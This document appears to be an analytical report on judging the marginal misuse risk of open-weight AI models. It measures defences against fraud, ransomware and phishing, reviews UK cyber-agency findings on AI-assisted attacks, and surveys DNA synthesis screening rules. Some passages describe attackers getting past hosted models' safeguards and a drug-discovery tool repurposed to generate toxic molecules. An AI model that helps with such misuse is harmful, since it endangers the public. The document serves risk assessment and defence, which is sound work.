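The shortage of evidence has become more pressing. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) made societal resilience a separate pillar of its research agenda because growing misuse had shown that prevention was not enough. Tse and colleagues go further and include resilience in the threshold for releasing a model. That makes sense in principle, but developers would have to judge how much harm a society can absorb, which researchers have barely begun to measure.

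### Two worked examples from 2024

In February 2024, Kapoor and colleagues applied their six-step framework to two misuse vectors and reached opposite conclusions. They called both analyses preliminary, and both concern the open models of that time.

The first was the automated search for vulnerabilities, software flaws that an attacker can exploit. The possible attackers ranged from individual hackers to states, and they already had good tools. Fuzzing programs, for example, feed software large numbers of unusual inputs to see what makes it fail. Attackers also have a natural advantage because they need only one usable flaw, while defenders have to guard against all of them.

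The paper lists three existing defences. Organisations layer their protections so a flaw in one layer does not expose everything behind it (defence in depth). They can run the same search tools on their own software and fix what they find, if they have the resources. Many also pay bug bounties to people who report flaws instead of exploiting them, which the paper says helps defenders "to some extent".

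Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk of open models to be low. They knew of no evidence that criminals had successfully used one to automate the search for software flaws. Dark web advertisements offered tools that did this, but it was unclear whether the tools used open models.

They also doubted that hosting a model would help much. A request to find flaws in code may come from a criminal or from the programmer who wrote it, so even a company that sees every request has trouble telling which are malicious. When they showed the same vulnerable code to ChatGPT and to Llama 2, an open model from Meta, both found the problem.

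The verdict depended on the assumptions that defenders would continue to have better access to the best tools and would invest in using them, and that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence. The paper did not estimate how often any of the three defences worked, so its verdict relied heavily on the absence of known attacks. That absence is weak evidence because the use of an open model leaves no central record. Open models have also become far better at cyberattacks since 2024, so the verdict does not describe current models.

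The second example was digitally altered intimate images made without the consent of the person shown. Individuals or online groups usually make them, and their targets include acquaintances and public figures. Photoshop and face-swapping software had made such images possible for years.

The existing defences against AI-generated non-consensual intimate images were weaker. Some open-source communities tried to discourage people from using their software to make these images, but Kapoor and colleagues thought this was unlikely to be enough, because the software was available from many places and ran on ordinary computers. Social media platforms could limit the spread of the images. The non-profit StopNCII coordinated the removal of known images across platforms, which helps only once somebody has identified an image.

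They judged the marginal risk considerable. Over the previous two years, people had used open models to make vast numbers of these images, with documented harm to victims. Users could fine-tune an open model to depict a specific person. Once someone had shared the fine-tuned model, a beginner could use it much more easily than Photoshop. Companies could enforce restrictions on the image generators they hosted, but users of open models could easily get round such restrictions.

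This verdict also rested on two assumptions. The first was that technical fixes for models already in circulation were hard or impossible, so people would keep misusing them even if future models had robust safeguards. The second was that if large platforms acted, abusers could move to small, anonymous or encrypted ones, where new laws might not reach them. Kapoor and colleagues did think it feasible to crack down on models tailored for making these images and on the distribution of the images.

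The assumption about older models limits how far the verdict applies to a new release. The verdict compares open models as a group with Photoshop and earlier software. If the older models will remain in use anyway, a new image generator that is no better than they are might add very little, even though the group has added a great deal. A developer would need to compare the new model separately with the best weights already public.

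The verdict on images has held up better than the one on cyberattacks. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* reports steep growth in AI misuse, particularly in cyberattacks and in "nudification", which makes a clothed person appear naked, and says that open-weight models are implicated in many misuse incidents. This supports the concern about images and counts against complacency about cyberattacks, but it does not show how many incidents would have happened without open models.

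### How seven earlier studies scored

Kapoor and colleagues also used the framework to review earlier research. They chose one study for each of seven misuse vectors and scored how fully it covered each step. Only one study covered all six steps. On existing defences, one study received a full mark, three a partial mark and three none.

A 2023 study of AI-generated child sexual abuse material by Thiel, Stroebel and Portnoff received the full mark. It described the relevant laws and how platforms moderate content, including databases of digital fingerprints for recognising known images. It also quantified the existing risk, finding that photorealistic computer-generated images made up less than 1 per cent of the abuse material on the forums it examined.

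The three studies with partial marks named some defences but did not say how well they worked:

- Seger and colleagues (2023), who covered malware among other risks, mentioned bug bounties but did not analyse in depth how much they helped.
- Gopal and colleagues (2023) asked whether an untrained person could obtain a virus capable of causing a pandemic. They discussed obstacles such as the small number of researchers who can assemble an influenza virus, and people's existing immunity. They left out controls on raw materials and on benchtop machines that make DNA.
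- Ovadya and Whittlestone (2019) described precautions taken by companies that sold synthetic voices and video, with little on whether those precautions worked.

Hazell (2023), on spear phishing (phishing tailored to a particular person), received no mark for this step. It briefly discussed some defences but hardly analysed how well the protections built into email services and operating systems work. Musser (2023) calculated how much language models could cut the cost of propaganda, and mentioned social media companies' efforts without assessing them. Lakatos (2023), on intimate images, did not examine any technical or legal defences.

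The difference between a partial mark and none seems small. Hazell and Seger et al. both mentioned defences briefly without showing their effect, yet one scored lower than the other. The stated reason for the only full mark doesn't mention a measured success rate either. The scores are therefore more useful as a record of what each study left out than as a ranking. Kapoor et al. add that an incomplete study is not necessarily wrong, but it doesn't show by itself that open models increase the risk.

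That distinction confused at least one reader, who pointed out in an online discussion of the paper that Hazell had shown that language models could significantly scale up spear phishing. The reader asked how this could count as no evidence of marginal risk. The authors replied that Hazell had shown that models can help write the emails, but not that the emails would get past spam filters and operating system protections, or that open models posed more risk than closed ones.

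The reader accepted that the study had not addressed these points, but still expected AI-written emails to get past defences at least as well as human-written ones. The researchers said they made no claim about that, but argued that even a hosted model could not be prevented from writing phishing emails, because the text is often innocent. The malicious part is the link or attachment, which the model never receives, and a model that refused to write any persuasive email would be useless to marketers.

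Another comment made a good case for hosting. A company that hosts a model can see a customer's login details and all their requests, and can compare them with those of other customers. Anderljung and Hazell had made a similar point a year earlier, that a single email may look like marketing but a company can investigate a user who repeatedly produces suspicious text.

The paper interprets the phishing study correctly, because a model that writes 1,000 convincing emails has not delivered any of them. But the missing evidence leaves the marginal risk unknown, so a developer could not cite the empty mark as a sign that the risk was low.

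### Common faults

The most common fault in these studies is naming a defence without saying what it achieves. Published catalogues encourage this because they are usually meant to collect ideas. Bernardi and colleagues list AI content detection among the defences against election manipulation, but they say that they make no claim about the merits of the measures they suggest. Someone who copied the entry into a risk assessment would be assuming that detection works. Anderljung and Hazell report that an early OpenAI detector caught 26 per cent of AI-written text and wrongly flagged 9 per cent of human writing.

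Researchers at Microsoft and Google estimated that people would encounter 300 times as much spam if companies did not invest in stopping it. This is much more informative than saying that spam filters exist, but the estimate covers all spam, most of which is crude and sent in bulk. A filter that stops nearly all of it might do worse against an email written for one person, so an analyst who used the figure for spear phishing would be treating two different threats as one.

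A broad description of a threat makes it hard to judge which defences apply. Kapoor and colleagues found that the study by Seger and colleagues described the malware threat in very general terms and did not identify clear attackers. Without those details, a reader can't tell whether bug bounties, the defence the study mentioned, are relevant. They may help against malware that exploits an unknown flaw, but not against malware that an employee installs by mistake.

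Another common fault is to list only the defences in or around the model. In 2021, two researchers changed a drug discovery program to look for toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. Within a few hours, on a 2015 MacBook, it produced more than 40,000 candidates, some predicted to be deadlier than known chemical weapons. An analyst who looked only at the software would find no defence, but somebody would still have to make the chemicals. Anderljung and Hazell think that measures at that stage, such as synthesis companies screening their orders, probably matter even more than restrictions on the AI.

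Musser's study of propaganda had a similar gap. It measured the cost of writing posts, but Kapoor and colleagues point out that running convincing accounts and avoiding moderation probably costs propagandists far more. If so, cheaper text would reduce their total costs only slightly, and the defences worth examining are those that find and remove fake accounts.

Some outside defences are easy to miss because nobody designed them with AI in mind. In the United States, for example, the Fair Credit Billing Act lets cardholders dispute unauthorised charges of more than $50. This leaves financial institutions with much of the loss from fraudulent payments, which gives them a reason to pay for systems that block such payments.

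## Measuring defences against cyberattacks and fraud

British banks publish something close to a true success rate for their fraud defences, because they can value both the payments they block and those they miss. In the first half of 2026 they stopped £810.5 million of unauthorised fraud, according to UK Finance, their trade body, cited in BriefTea's *UK fraud losses reach £659.5m in six months, up 8%*. Unauthorised fraud means that somebody other than the account holder makes the payment, for example with a stolen card. Criminals stole another £343.5 million this way, according to Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026). The banks therefore stopped 70 per cent of the about £1,154 million that criminals tried to take.

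The 70 per cent figure excludes authorised push payment fraud, in which a criminal persuades the account holder to send the money. Victims lost £316 million this way, 22 per cent more than a year earlier, while unauthorised losses fell by 2 per cent. If the banks had stopped none of these authorised payments, their combined success rate across both kinds of fraud would be 55 per cent. The real rate is higher, and how much higher depends on how many authorised payments they stopped.

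Anyone assessing a language model should care more about authorised fraud than unauthorised fraud, because language models are good at writing persuasive messages and a customer who has been talked into a payment will pass every login check. Many of the relevant defences lie outside the bank. Computer Weekly's *UK Finance ‘shocked but not surprised’ by rise in fraud* (2026) reports that two-thirds of these scams begin on technology platforms. UK Finance represents banks, so it is unsurprising that it wants tougher duties on technology and telecoms companies, but bank records do miss every scam that a platform removes before anyone sees it.

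The value of fraud can also follow a different trend from the number of cases. Unauthorised cases fell by 17 per cent to 1.64 million, but the money lost hardly fell, so the average loss per case rose by about 18 per cent, to roughly £209. The success rate depends on how banks count blocked payments. If a bank blocks three attempts to spend £500 on a stolen card, it could record either £500 or £1,500 of prevented fraud.

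*UK Fraud Cases Hit Record High* (Muncaster, 2026) reports more than 220,000 cases for the same six months in the National Fraud Database, which is run by Cifas, a fraud prevention organisation. This was the highest number ever for the first half of a year, and account takeover and identity fraud drove the increase. UK Finance's total fell from 2.07 million cases to 1.78 million. The two counts can both be right, since Cifas counts entries in a shared database and UK Finance counts payment fraud. An analyst therefore has to choose which type of fraud to measure before judging whether fraud is rising.

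None of these totals separates scams that used AI from those that didn't. The 22 per cent rise in authorised fraud is consistent with AI making scammers more persuasive, but it could have other causes.

### Logins, patches and backups

Figures for defences against hacking often measure how many organisations have a defence rather than how often it works. SaferAI, an AI risk research organisation, collected many such figures in its report *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, December 2025). Most come from companies that sell security products, and the report treats them as rough evidence.

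Multi-factor authentication, for example, requires a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone, so a stolen password is not enough to log in. JumpCloud, which sells software for managing logins, found in 2025 that 34 per cent of medium-sized companies used it, compared with 87 per cent of large ones. These figures don't measure how often it stops attacks. A company may also be counted as using it when some of its accounts lack the extra check, and Murray and colleagues suspect that these often include administrators' accounts.

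Patching means installing the fixes that software makers issue for security flaws. In 2023 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and National Crime Agency reported that 10 per cent of devices may still lack a fix four months after its release. Criminals usually have working attack code within a week of the release. Two companies that both patch 90 per cent of their devices within four months would report the same figure, even if one did it in three days and the other left those devices exposed until the last fortnight.

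Which flaws a company fixes also matters. The security company Qualys found reliable, ready-made attack code for only 206, or 0.77 per cent, of the flaws disclosed in 2023. A company could fix 99 per cent of that year's flaws and still miss all 206. A more useful measure would be how long companies take to fix the flaws that criminals actually use.

At least one figure for backups resembles a success rate. Sophos, another security company, found that 57 per cent of attackers' attempts to compromise backups succeeded, so the protection held 43 per cent of the time. Invenio IT, which sells backup services, says that 58 per cent of backups fail during recovery, with causes that include old technology and poor testing as well as malware. Multiplying these two percentages would not give the chance that a company recovers, because they overlap and may describe different groups of companies.

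### Email filters and staff training

Official surveys count the attacks that organisations notice. The UK government's *Cyber Security Breaches Survey 2025*, which Murray and colleagues cite, found that 43 per cent of businesses, or about 612,000, had identified a breach or attack in the previous 12 months. This was lower than the year before, mainly because fewer micro and small businesses had identified phishing.

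The fall in the survey's figure may mean that email filters are blocking more phishing, but criminals might also have sent fewer emails, or staff might have failed to recognise more of them. AI-written phishing that fooled everybody would lower the figure too.

A controlled test avoids this problem. The tester sends a fixed set of messages to accounts behind the filter and counts how many arrive. The result applies only to that filter, its settings on that day and the messages in the set.

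Staff training needs a separate test, usually a simulated phishing email that records who clicks. Companies normally set their filters to let these emails through so that staff see them. If employees click more often on AI-written messages than on human-written ones, the AI's messages are more convincing. But like Hazell's phishing study, the test doesn't show that the messages would have reached the inbox. A click also doesn't prove that the company would have lost anything, because other defences may still stop the attack.

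Even a real improvement in the click rate may do little to protect the company as a whole. Imagine that a criminal emails 50 employees and each has a 10 per cent chance of clicking. If they act independently, the chance that at least one clicks is 99.5 per cent. Training that cuts each person's chance to 8 per cent lowers that chance only to 98.5 per cent. The same training might help much more if it led one employee to report the email quickly, so that the company could delete the other copies, but the click rate would not measure this.

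### More attempts and patchy adoption

A defence can improve every year while more attacks get through, because the number that get through is the number of attempts multiplied by the defence's failure rate. If attempts double, the failure rate has to halve to keep that number constant, so a filter that stops 99 per cent of attacks would need to stop 99.5 per cent. If attempts rise tenfold, it would need to stop 99.9 per cent.

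Patchy adoption has a similar effect. Suppose a criminal tries one stolen password at each of 1,000 medium-sized companies, and that multi-factor authentication stops 99 per cent of these attempts where a company uses it, while companies without it stop none. At JumpCloud's adoption rate of 34 per cent, about 663 attempts succeed, so only about a third are stopped. If these companies adopted it at the rate for large companies, 87 per cent, about 139 would succeed.

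In that example, improving the technology until it stops 99.9 per cent of attempts would prevent only three more break-ins, while raising adoption from 34 to 50 per cent would prevent about 158 more. These figures overstate the protection if the criminal can find out which companies lack the defence and attack only those, because every attempt would then succeed.

Cheaper attempts can also weaken deterrence. If an attempt costs a criminal $50 and a success earns $10,000, they break even when one attempt in 200 works. If AI cuts the cost to $5, they need only one success in 2,000. A defence that lets through one attempt in 1,000 would therefore make the crime unprofitable at $50 per attempt but not at $5. AI can therefore increase harm just by lowering attackers' costs, even if each attempt is no harder to stop.

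### The NCSC's November 2026 statement

The NCSC's blog post of November 24, 2026, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, provides some evidence of this. It is about attackers who use AI agents, and Martin (2026) quotes its main points in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*. The agency had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, and organisations in several sectors had reported incidents. The attackers were using software that security professionals had built to test their clients' defences.

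The post says these tools work faster than people, search more exhaustively, learn instantly from failures and cost little to run at scale. It also says they exploited no new weaknesses and gave attackers no capability that a typical attacker lacked. The tools are also noisy, so defenders can easily detect them for now, though later versions may be stealthier. The NCSC said best practice could have prevented nearly everything it had seen.

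This is good evidence that AI has made attacks cheaper and more frequent. It is much weaker evidence that AI gets past properly installed defences, and if anything it suggests the opposite. The NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), part of its annual review, similarly concludes that AI is highly likely to increase attackers' speed, scale and efficiency but unlikely to change their goals.

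"Nearly everything" can't be converted into a success rate, because the NCSC did not say how many attacks there had been or how many had failed. It could also judge only the attacks it knew about. The statement describes what good practice could do, so if a third of organisations follow it, the rest remain open to attack. The NCSC warned that a forgotten key or unprotected connection that might once have gone unnoticed for years can now be found in minutes.

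According to the post, costs have fallen largely because the attack software is widely available and attackers can combine it with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", who sell illicit access to hosted models. An analyst can't treat the whole rise as the marginal risk of open weights, since without open models some of these attackers would presumably have used resold access. Anyone deciding whether to release a model needs to know how many would have done so, and at what cost.

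The situation was also changing quickly. Three weeks earlier, Martin (2026) had reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that experts saw a surge in software flaws being discovered, but no corresponding rise in flaws being exploited. Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, said that large technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and that the Linux kernel project had patched more than a thousand in a month. This helps people who install updates promptly, but those who don't will have more unpatched flaws with each update they miss.

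David Chismon, who co-wrote the post, had recently warned that AI would probably help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because autonomous defensive systems were not yet mature enough to rely on. His warning casts some doubt on the 2024 judgement that open models added little to the search for software flaws, which assumed that defenders would keep the advantage. On December 1, the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* said that the progress of frontier models "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". The reassurance in the November post applies to attacks the agency had seen by then, so a developer should be careful about relying on it for a model released in 2027.

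### SaferAI's nine risk models

The NCSC described what had happened but gave no numbers. Murray and colleagues tried to quantify what AI adds to cybercrime, at a time when little of that effect had been measured. They built nine models, each for one kind of attacker, target and attack, and estimated the annual damage in dollars with and without AI.

They chose the nine by combining lists of attackers, targets and methods, then dropping combinations that were unrealistic, rare or nearly identical to others. Four cybersecurity experts helped refine the selection. Attackers range from amateurs to the best state agencies, on a five-level scale that other researchers published in 2024. The last column of the table shows whether the estimated damage rose or fell when attackers used the best AI available in October 2025.

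| Scenario | Attacker | Damage with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing that leads to invoice fraud | Lone amateur | Higher |
| Data theft and extortion | One to three people | Higher |
| Stealing logins to sell to other criminals | One to three people | Higher |
| Knocking an online service offline | Gang of about ten professionals | Higher |
| Ransomware against a small business | Gang of about ten professionals | Higher |
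| Ransomware against a large company | Gang of about ten professionals | Lower |
| Sabotage of a regional electricity supplier | Leading state-level group | Higher |
| Sabotage of a major electricity supplier | Leading state-level group | Higher |
| Espionage against a weapons maker | Top state agency | Lower |

Every risk model multiplies the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes in a year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from each success. Defences mainly affect the probability of success.

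The researchers first estimated the four factors for what Alaga and Chen call a pre-AI baseline, a world in which attackers had no AI or AI too weak to help. They took figures from government agencies, police, security companies and the specialist press, mostly covering the previous two or three years, before criminals had widely adopted AI. One outside expert then reviewed each model in full, and the team usually accepted the expert's suggested changes. The researchers acknowledge that reviewers who start from a finished model may stay too close to its numbers.

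To account for AI, the researchers used two sets of test problems. Cybench has 40 hacking puzzles from competitions, and BountyBench has 40 real software flaws for which companies had paid rewards. The researchers asked the experts roughly how the number of attackers, or their chance of success, would change if an AI system could solve problems up to a given level of difficulty. Each expert gave a best guess, a highest and lowest plausible value, and their confidence that the truth lay in between. They discussed their reasons in a workshop and then estimated again.

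The method is slow: a single scenario required about 50 estimates from each expert. Only nine of the 43 experts the team approached agreed to take part, and they worked on just one scenario, ransomware against a small business. For the other eight scenarios, the team asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to play five imaginary experts with different backgrounds, and one human expert checked the answers for implausible values.

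A computer then drew random values from the ranges, multiplied the four factors and repeated this many times (a Monte Carlo simulation). This produced a spread of possible damage for each scenario, with the average as the main figure. The team ran the simulation for the best AI of October 2025, which could solve 55 per cent of Cybench and 12.5 per cent of BountyBench, and for a hypothetical AI that could solve every task in both.

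### What the models found

Seven of the nine scenarios showed more damage with the AI of October 2025 than without AI. Damage from amateur phishing rose the most, because the simulated experts thought AI would help with researching victims and writing personal emails. Damage was significantly higher still with the imagined AI. No single factor explained the increases. AI seemed to bring in more attackers in some scenarios, and to raise their chance of success or the damage from each successful attack in others. The number of attempts per attacker was never the main cause.

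In the models, AI led more ransomware gangs to attack small businesses, and many more of those attacks succeeded. There was little sign that it let gangs move on to larger companies. If this is right, a release assessment should focus most on the organisations with the weakest defences, which are also the least likely to publish data.

The researchers included only scenarios in which they expected AI to help noticeably, so a high count was likely. The result of seven out of nine therefore doesn't measure the share of cybercrime that AI makes worse.

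The two falls are also less reassuring than they look. The simulated experts argued that the AI of the time might mislead skilled attackers and slow them down, which is possible. But they also gave narrower ranges than the baseline, leaving out some of its very high values, and this lowers the average even if the most likely outcome stays the same. Murray and colleagues think both causes contributed, and the narrower ranges could also have lowered the results in the other scenarios.

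Comparison with human experts gives another reason to suspect that the simulated experts' estimates are too low. When both groups assessed the small-business scenario, their probabilities differed by only 6 per cent on average. For quantities, such as the number of attackers, the simulated experts' figures were often lower, by as much as 70 per cent. The human experts estimated much larger increases in total damage, in some comparisons more than ten times as large. However, one human expert apparently overlooked the baseline for a factor and gave a value with AI that was three times lower.

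### The small-business ransomware example

In a ransomware attack, criminals lock a victim's data and demand payment to release it. In this example, the gangs also steal the data and threaten to publish it. Their targets are companies with 75 to 250 employees and annual revenue of $10 million to $50 million. Murray and colleagues assume these companies generally handle the basics of security well. The table gives their estimates for a world without AI.

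| Factor | Most likely value | Low and high estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 10 | 1 to 40 |
| Attempts per gang per year | 200 | 75 to 500 |
| Probability that an attempt succeeds | 6.4% | Given only for separate stages |
| Damage per successful attack | About $0.8 million | Ransom: $50,000 to $400,000; recovery: $0.3 million to $1.5 million |

Ten gangs that each make 200 attempts a year make 2,000 attempts between them. At a success rate of 6.4 per cent, 128 of those attempts succeed, each causing about $0.8 million in damage, for a total of roughly $102 million a year.

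The defences in this example stop 93.6 per cent of attempts, which leaves 128 successful attacks. If AI doubled the number of attempts and changed nothing else, 256 would succeed. To get back to 128, the companies would have to stop 96.8 per cent of attempts.

The 6.4 per cent is the product of the attacker's chances of success at a series of stages, nine of which defenders have some chance of blocking. No stage stops more than half of the attackers who reach it, and some stop only one in ten, but together they stop nearly all attackers, which is the principle of defence in depth. Small gains for the attacker also compound. If AI raised the chance of success at each of the nine stages by a twentieth, say from 60 to 63 per cent, the overall probability would rise from 6.4 to 9.9 per cent, and successful attacks would rise from 128 to about 198.

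Some of the inputs are little more than informed guesses. To estimate the number of gangs, the researchers assumed that 700 criminal groups rent ransomware from its makers, then narrowed these down by size, choice of victim and method to about ten. If the other factors stayed the same, the annual damage would be about $10 million with one gang and about $410 million with 40.

They estimated the number of attempts per year in three ways, getting 150 from the working hours of a ten-person gang, 350 from records of past attacks, and 400 from the income needed to keep a gang together. They settled on 200, giving more weight to the first. The second method divides known successes by an assumed success rate of 10 per cent. Using the researchers' own final figure of 6.4 per cent instead would have given nearly 550, above their high estimate. The example's number of attempts or chance of success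 may therefore be too low, or the records may describe a different sort of gang.

The measured success rate of defences also depends on what counts as an attempt. Here, an attempt begins only once a gang has picked a company with a weakness it may be able to use. One source the researchers consulted counted 493 million ransomware attempts worldwide in 2022, probably by including every automated scan or email. Divided among an estimated 3,000 criminals, that would be about 160,000 attempts each for a handful of successes. Defences would then appear to stop more than 99.99 per cent of attempts instead of 93.6 per cent, though companies would be no safer.

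The damage figure combines ransom payments and recovery costs. The researchers assumed that 30 per cent of victims pay an average ransom of $550,000, which works out at $165,000 per successful attack. Recovery, including lost business and staff time, costs another $650,000. Victims bear the recovery costs whether or not they pay the ransom, so a law that stopped every ransom payment would still leave about four-fifths of the damage, unless it also discouraged attacks.

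As a check, the team scaled up the gangs' ransom income to cover all 3,000 criminals and got about $600 million a year. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments, put worldwide ransom payments at $813 million in 2024. The two figures are reasonably close for a calculation like this, but comparing them tests only the gangs' income, not the four factors separately. If the team estimated too few attempts and too high a success rate, the errors could cancel out.

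### How far to trust the numbers

In this example, the simulated experts' most likely figure for total damage with the AI of October 2025 was about $103 million. This figure is not comparable with the $102 million baseline, which multiplies the most likely value of each factor. The $103 million is the peak of a simulated distribution that runs from about $9 million at the 5th percentile to $1.7 billion at the 95th. The similarity of the two figures therefore doesn't show that AI made no difference. When the researchers compared averages from the simulation, they found an increase.

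Murray and colleagues advise against "making use of the exact numbers for decision-making at this time". They think the models are more useful for comparisons, such as which kind of attack AI helps most or which defence to fund first. This seems right, particularly for the eight scenarios where no panel of human experts made the estimates.

Numbers are still worth publishing because people can check them. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, give the example of a model that predicts a tenfold rise in damage. If actual losses hardly change from year to year, the modellers know that something was wrong and can look for it. Somebody who had predicted a "significant" rise could always claim to have been right. Murray, Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that there is still little data on harm that can be linked directly to AI, so few such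 checks are possible yet.

The models also leave out how defenders would respond. The researchers expected attackers to adopt AI faster than defenders, which agrees with Chismon's warning, but assuming that defences won't change becomes less realistic over longer periods. However, AI has improved a great deal since October 2025, so the results for that month's systems may now be too low.

The researchers assume that attackers can use all of an AI system's capabilities, either because they have bypassed a hosted model's safeguards or because they have modified an open model. This assumption suits open-weight models well, since a developer about to publish weights would have to make it too.

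The baseline suits them less well because it leaves out the open models that criminals can already download. The four factors would still work for a comparison with those models, but someone would have to re-estimate all four, starting with how many of the 2,000 attempts already involve AI.

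## Measuring defences against biological misuse

Murray and colleagues could base their ransomware estimates on past attacks. Almost no comparable data exist for biological weapons. *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), a field guide from the US think tank IFP, reports no known case of anyone using synthetic DNA to build a weapon. Its authors work at Sentinel Bio, which funds projects to screen DNA orders, so they know the field well but also have a stake in it.

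Analysts can find out which defences exist, who has to use them and how some of them performed in tests, but very little of this information shows how often the defences succeed.

### The layers between information and harm

A person who has read how to make a dangerous pathogen still has to get the materials, do the laboratory work and avoid attention while doing it. Different defences apply at each stage.

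Many biologists order custom DNA from companies that make it to a given sequence. In DNA synthesis screening, the supplier can compare the sequence with a database of dangerous ones and check that the customer is a real researcher with a plausible reason for wanting it. IFP describes a comparison that found synthetic DNA a more promising point for society to intervene than any of more than 200 others, from pipettes to safety cabinets. A DNA supplier can see who is buying and which sequence they want, while a pipette supplier can infer nothing about a buyer's intentions from an order, because every biology laboratory buys pipettes.

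Controls on materials and equipment cover the rest of the supply chain. They include border checks and rules for benchtop synthesisers, which make DNA inside a laboratory. US border agents can seize suspect biological material but have no standard protocols for identifying it, according to *Enhancing Border Biosecurity in the Age of AI-Enabled Biology* (Atanda, 2026).

Laboratory oversight deals with people who already have access, like the radicalised graduate researcher in Zhang's example profile. The US government issued a new policy on high-risk research in 2026. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) quotes the director of the National Institutes of Health on its three principles: some research is too risky to pursue, the whole biomedical field must monitor risks, and researchers, institutions and funders are accountable for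 reporting them. An auditor could check whether a university files its reports, but that would not show whether anyone there would notice a colleague planning an attack.

Disease surveillance and medical countermeasures, such as vaccines, limit the harm after a pathogen is released. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) adds attribution, or working out who was responsible, and treats it as a deterrent. It uses the COVID-19 pandemic as a stress test of the monitoring systems of the time. The pandemic also tested vaccines. Their rollout was the fastest in history, yet IFP notes that low-income countries waited more than two years for adequate coverage. If an attack came soon, IFP expects much the same response as in 2020, with lockdowns and then a wait for vaccines.

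These later layers also depend on budgets. The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump administration strengthens biosecurity against potential AI threats* describes the US government reviving biosecurity work years after making deep cuts to the departments responsible. An assessment that counts a surveillance programme as a defence should therefore check that the programme still has staff.

### Who has to screen DNA orders

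Screening of DNA orders started as a voluntary practice. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces it to 2002, when scientists first built a virus from synthetic DNA. Private organisations developed screening software for suppliers a few years later. Leading suppliers in the US, Europe, the UK and China have since screened orders voluntarily through the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group.

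In 2024, the US government first required recipients of federal life sciences funding to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that followed a screening framework, according to the *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* page from ASPR, the government's health preparedness agency. But suppliers only had to declare that they screened. According to IFP, independent tests later found that some suppliers that had declared this did not screen well enough.

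A stricter policy replaced it on November 5, 2026. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, sets out the main changes:

- Federally funded buyers must use certified suppliers, for both synthetic DNA and benchtop machines.
- Certified suppliers must use screening software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. They also have to check who their customers are, tell the authorities about suspicious orders and hold on to their records for eight years or more.
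- NIST will test the software and the suppliers instead of relying on their own declarations.
- A buyer who breaks the rules can lose funding at once and be ineligible for more for up to five years.

The policy takes full effect only in October 2027, and it does not bind privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. Suppliers with both covered and exempt customers may choose to screen everyone, but they don't have to. NIST's duties also depend on available funding. Drew Endy of Stanford University calls the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress but doubts that the funding is certain, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of an article in Science.

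Two bills in Congress would go further. One of them, the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (U.S. Congress, 2026), would direct the Secretary of Commerce to write binding rules. Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced it in January. Neither bill had become law when NTI reviewed them on November 12.

In December 2025 the European Commission described national rules on screening as "divergent or absent" and proposed a Biotech Act to harmonise them. White & Case's *EU Biotech Act*, a law firm's summary, says that the Act would introduce screening and reporting duties for certain high-risk products and for benchtop machines. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) still listed it as a legislative proposal in April. More recently, Save Our Seeds' *GM microbes* (2026), a campaign group's article, reported that Parliament has adopted a position on genetically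 modified microbes and that negotiations start on December 7. Those negotiations concern a companion directive, while the screening duty is in a separate regulation.

The UK government has named mandatory screening a priority, but as of June 2026 IFP knew of no mandate in force anywhere. IFP cites an analysis by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and RAND Europe, which estimated that mandatory screening in the UK would return £3.50 for every £1 spent, a net benefit of £150 million a year over 20 years. The estimate includes the value of preventing pandemics, so it must assume how likely those pandemics are and how often screening would work, and nobody has measured either.

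National rules can affect screening in other countries. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) argues that access to the US market may spread screening faster than diplomacy would. The IFP guide gives one example, a German supplier that said it had adopted a premium screening tool because its customers wanted to qualify for US grants.

### How much of the market screens

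IFP counts roughly 200 companies that sell gene-length DNA. About 33 per cent are in China, 25 per cent in the United States and 11 per cent in the EU. It gives no figure for the share that screen, saying only that voluntary screening has not reached a critical mass. Its figure of more than 80 per cent of suppliers checking both orders and customers is a target for 2030, not a measurement of current practice.

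Even if the share of orders that are screened were measured, it might not show how likely a malicious order is to be screened. Suppose the two largest of ten suppliers handle 80 per cent of orders and are the only ones that screen. Screening would then cover 80 per cent of orders but only 20 per cent of suppliers. The 80 per cent figure reflects where ordinary customers shop, and a malicious customer may choose a supplier differently.

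The 80 per cent target comes partly from a model that Sentinel Bio built with the biosecurity expert Rocco Casagrande. The model represents a hypothetical attack as a series of steps, each with its own probability. Fear of discovery may deter the attacker from ordering anything. If they order, the supplier may screen the order, and screening may catch it. A supplier that catches the order may report the attacker to the police. An attacker who fails can try again unless they are arrested or discouraged.

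In this model, low coverage has almost no benefit, even when it rises from 10 to 20 per cent, but the benefit grows quickly once coverage passes 50 to 60 per cent. If the US and the EU both required every supplier to screen, that would cover about 36 per cent of companies, well below this range. Adding China would raise this to about 69 per cent. Voluntary screening elsewhere would increase both figures.

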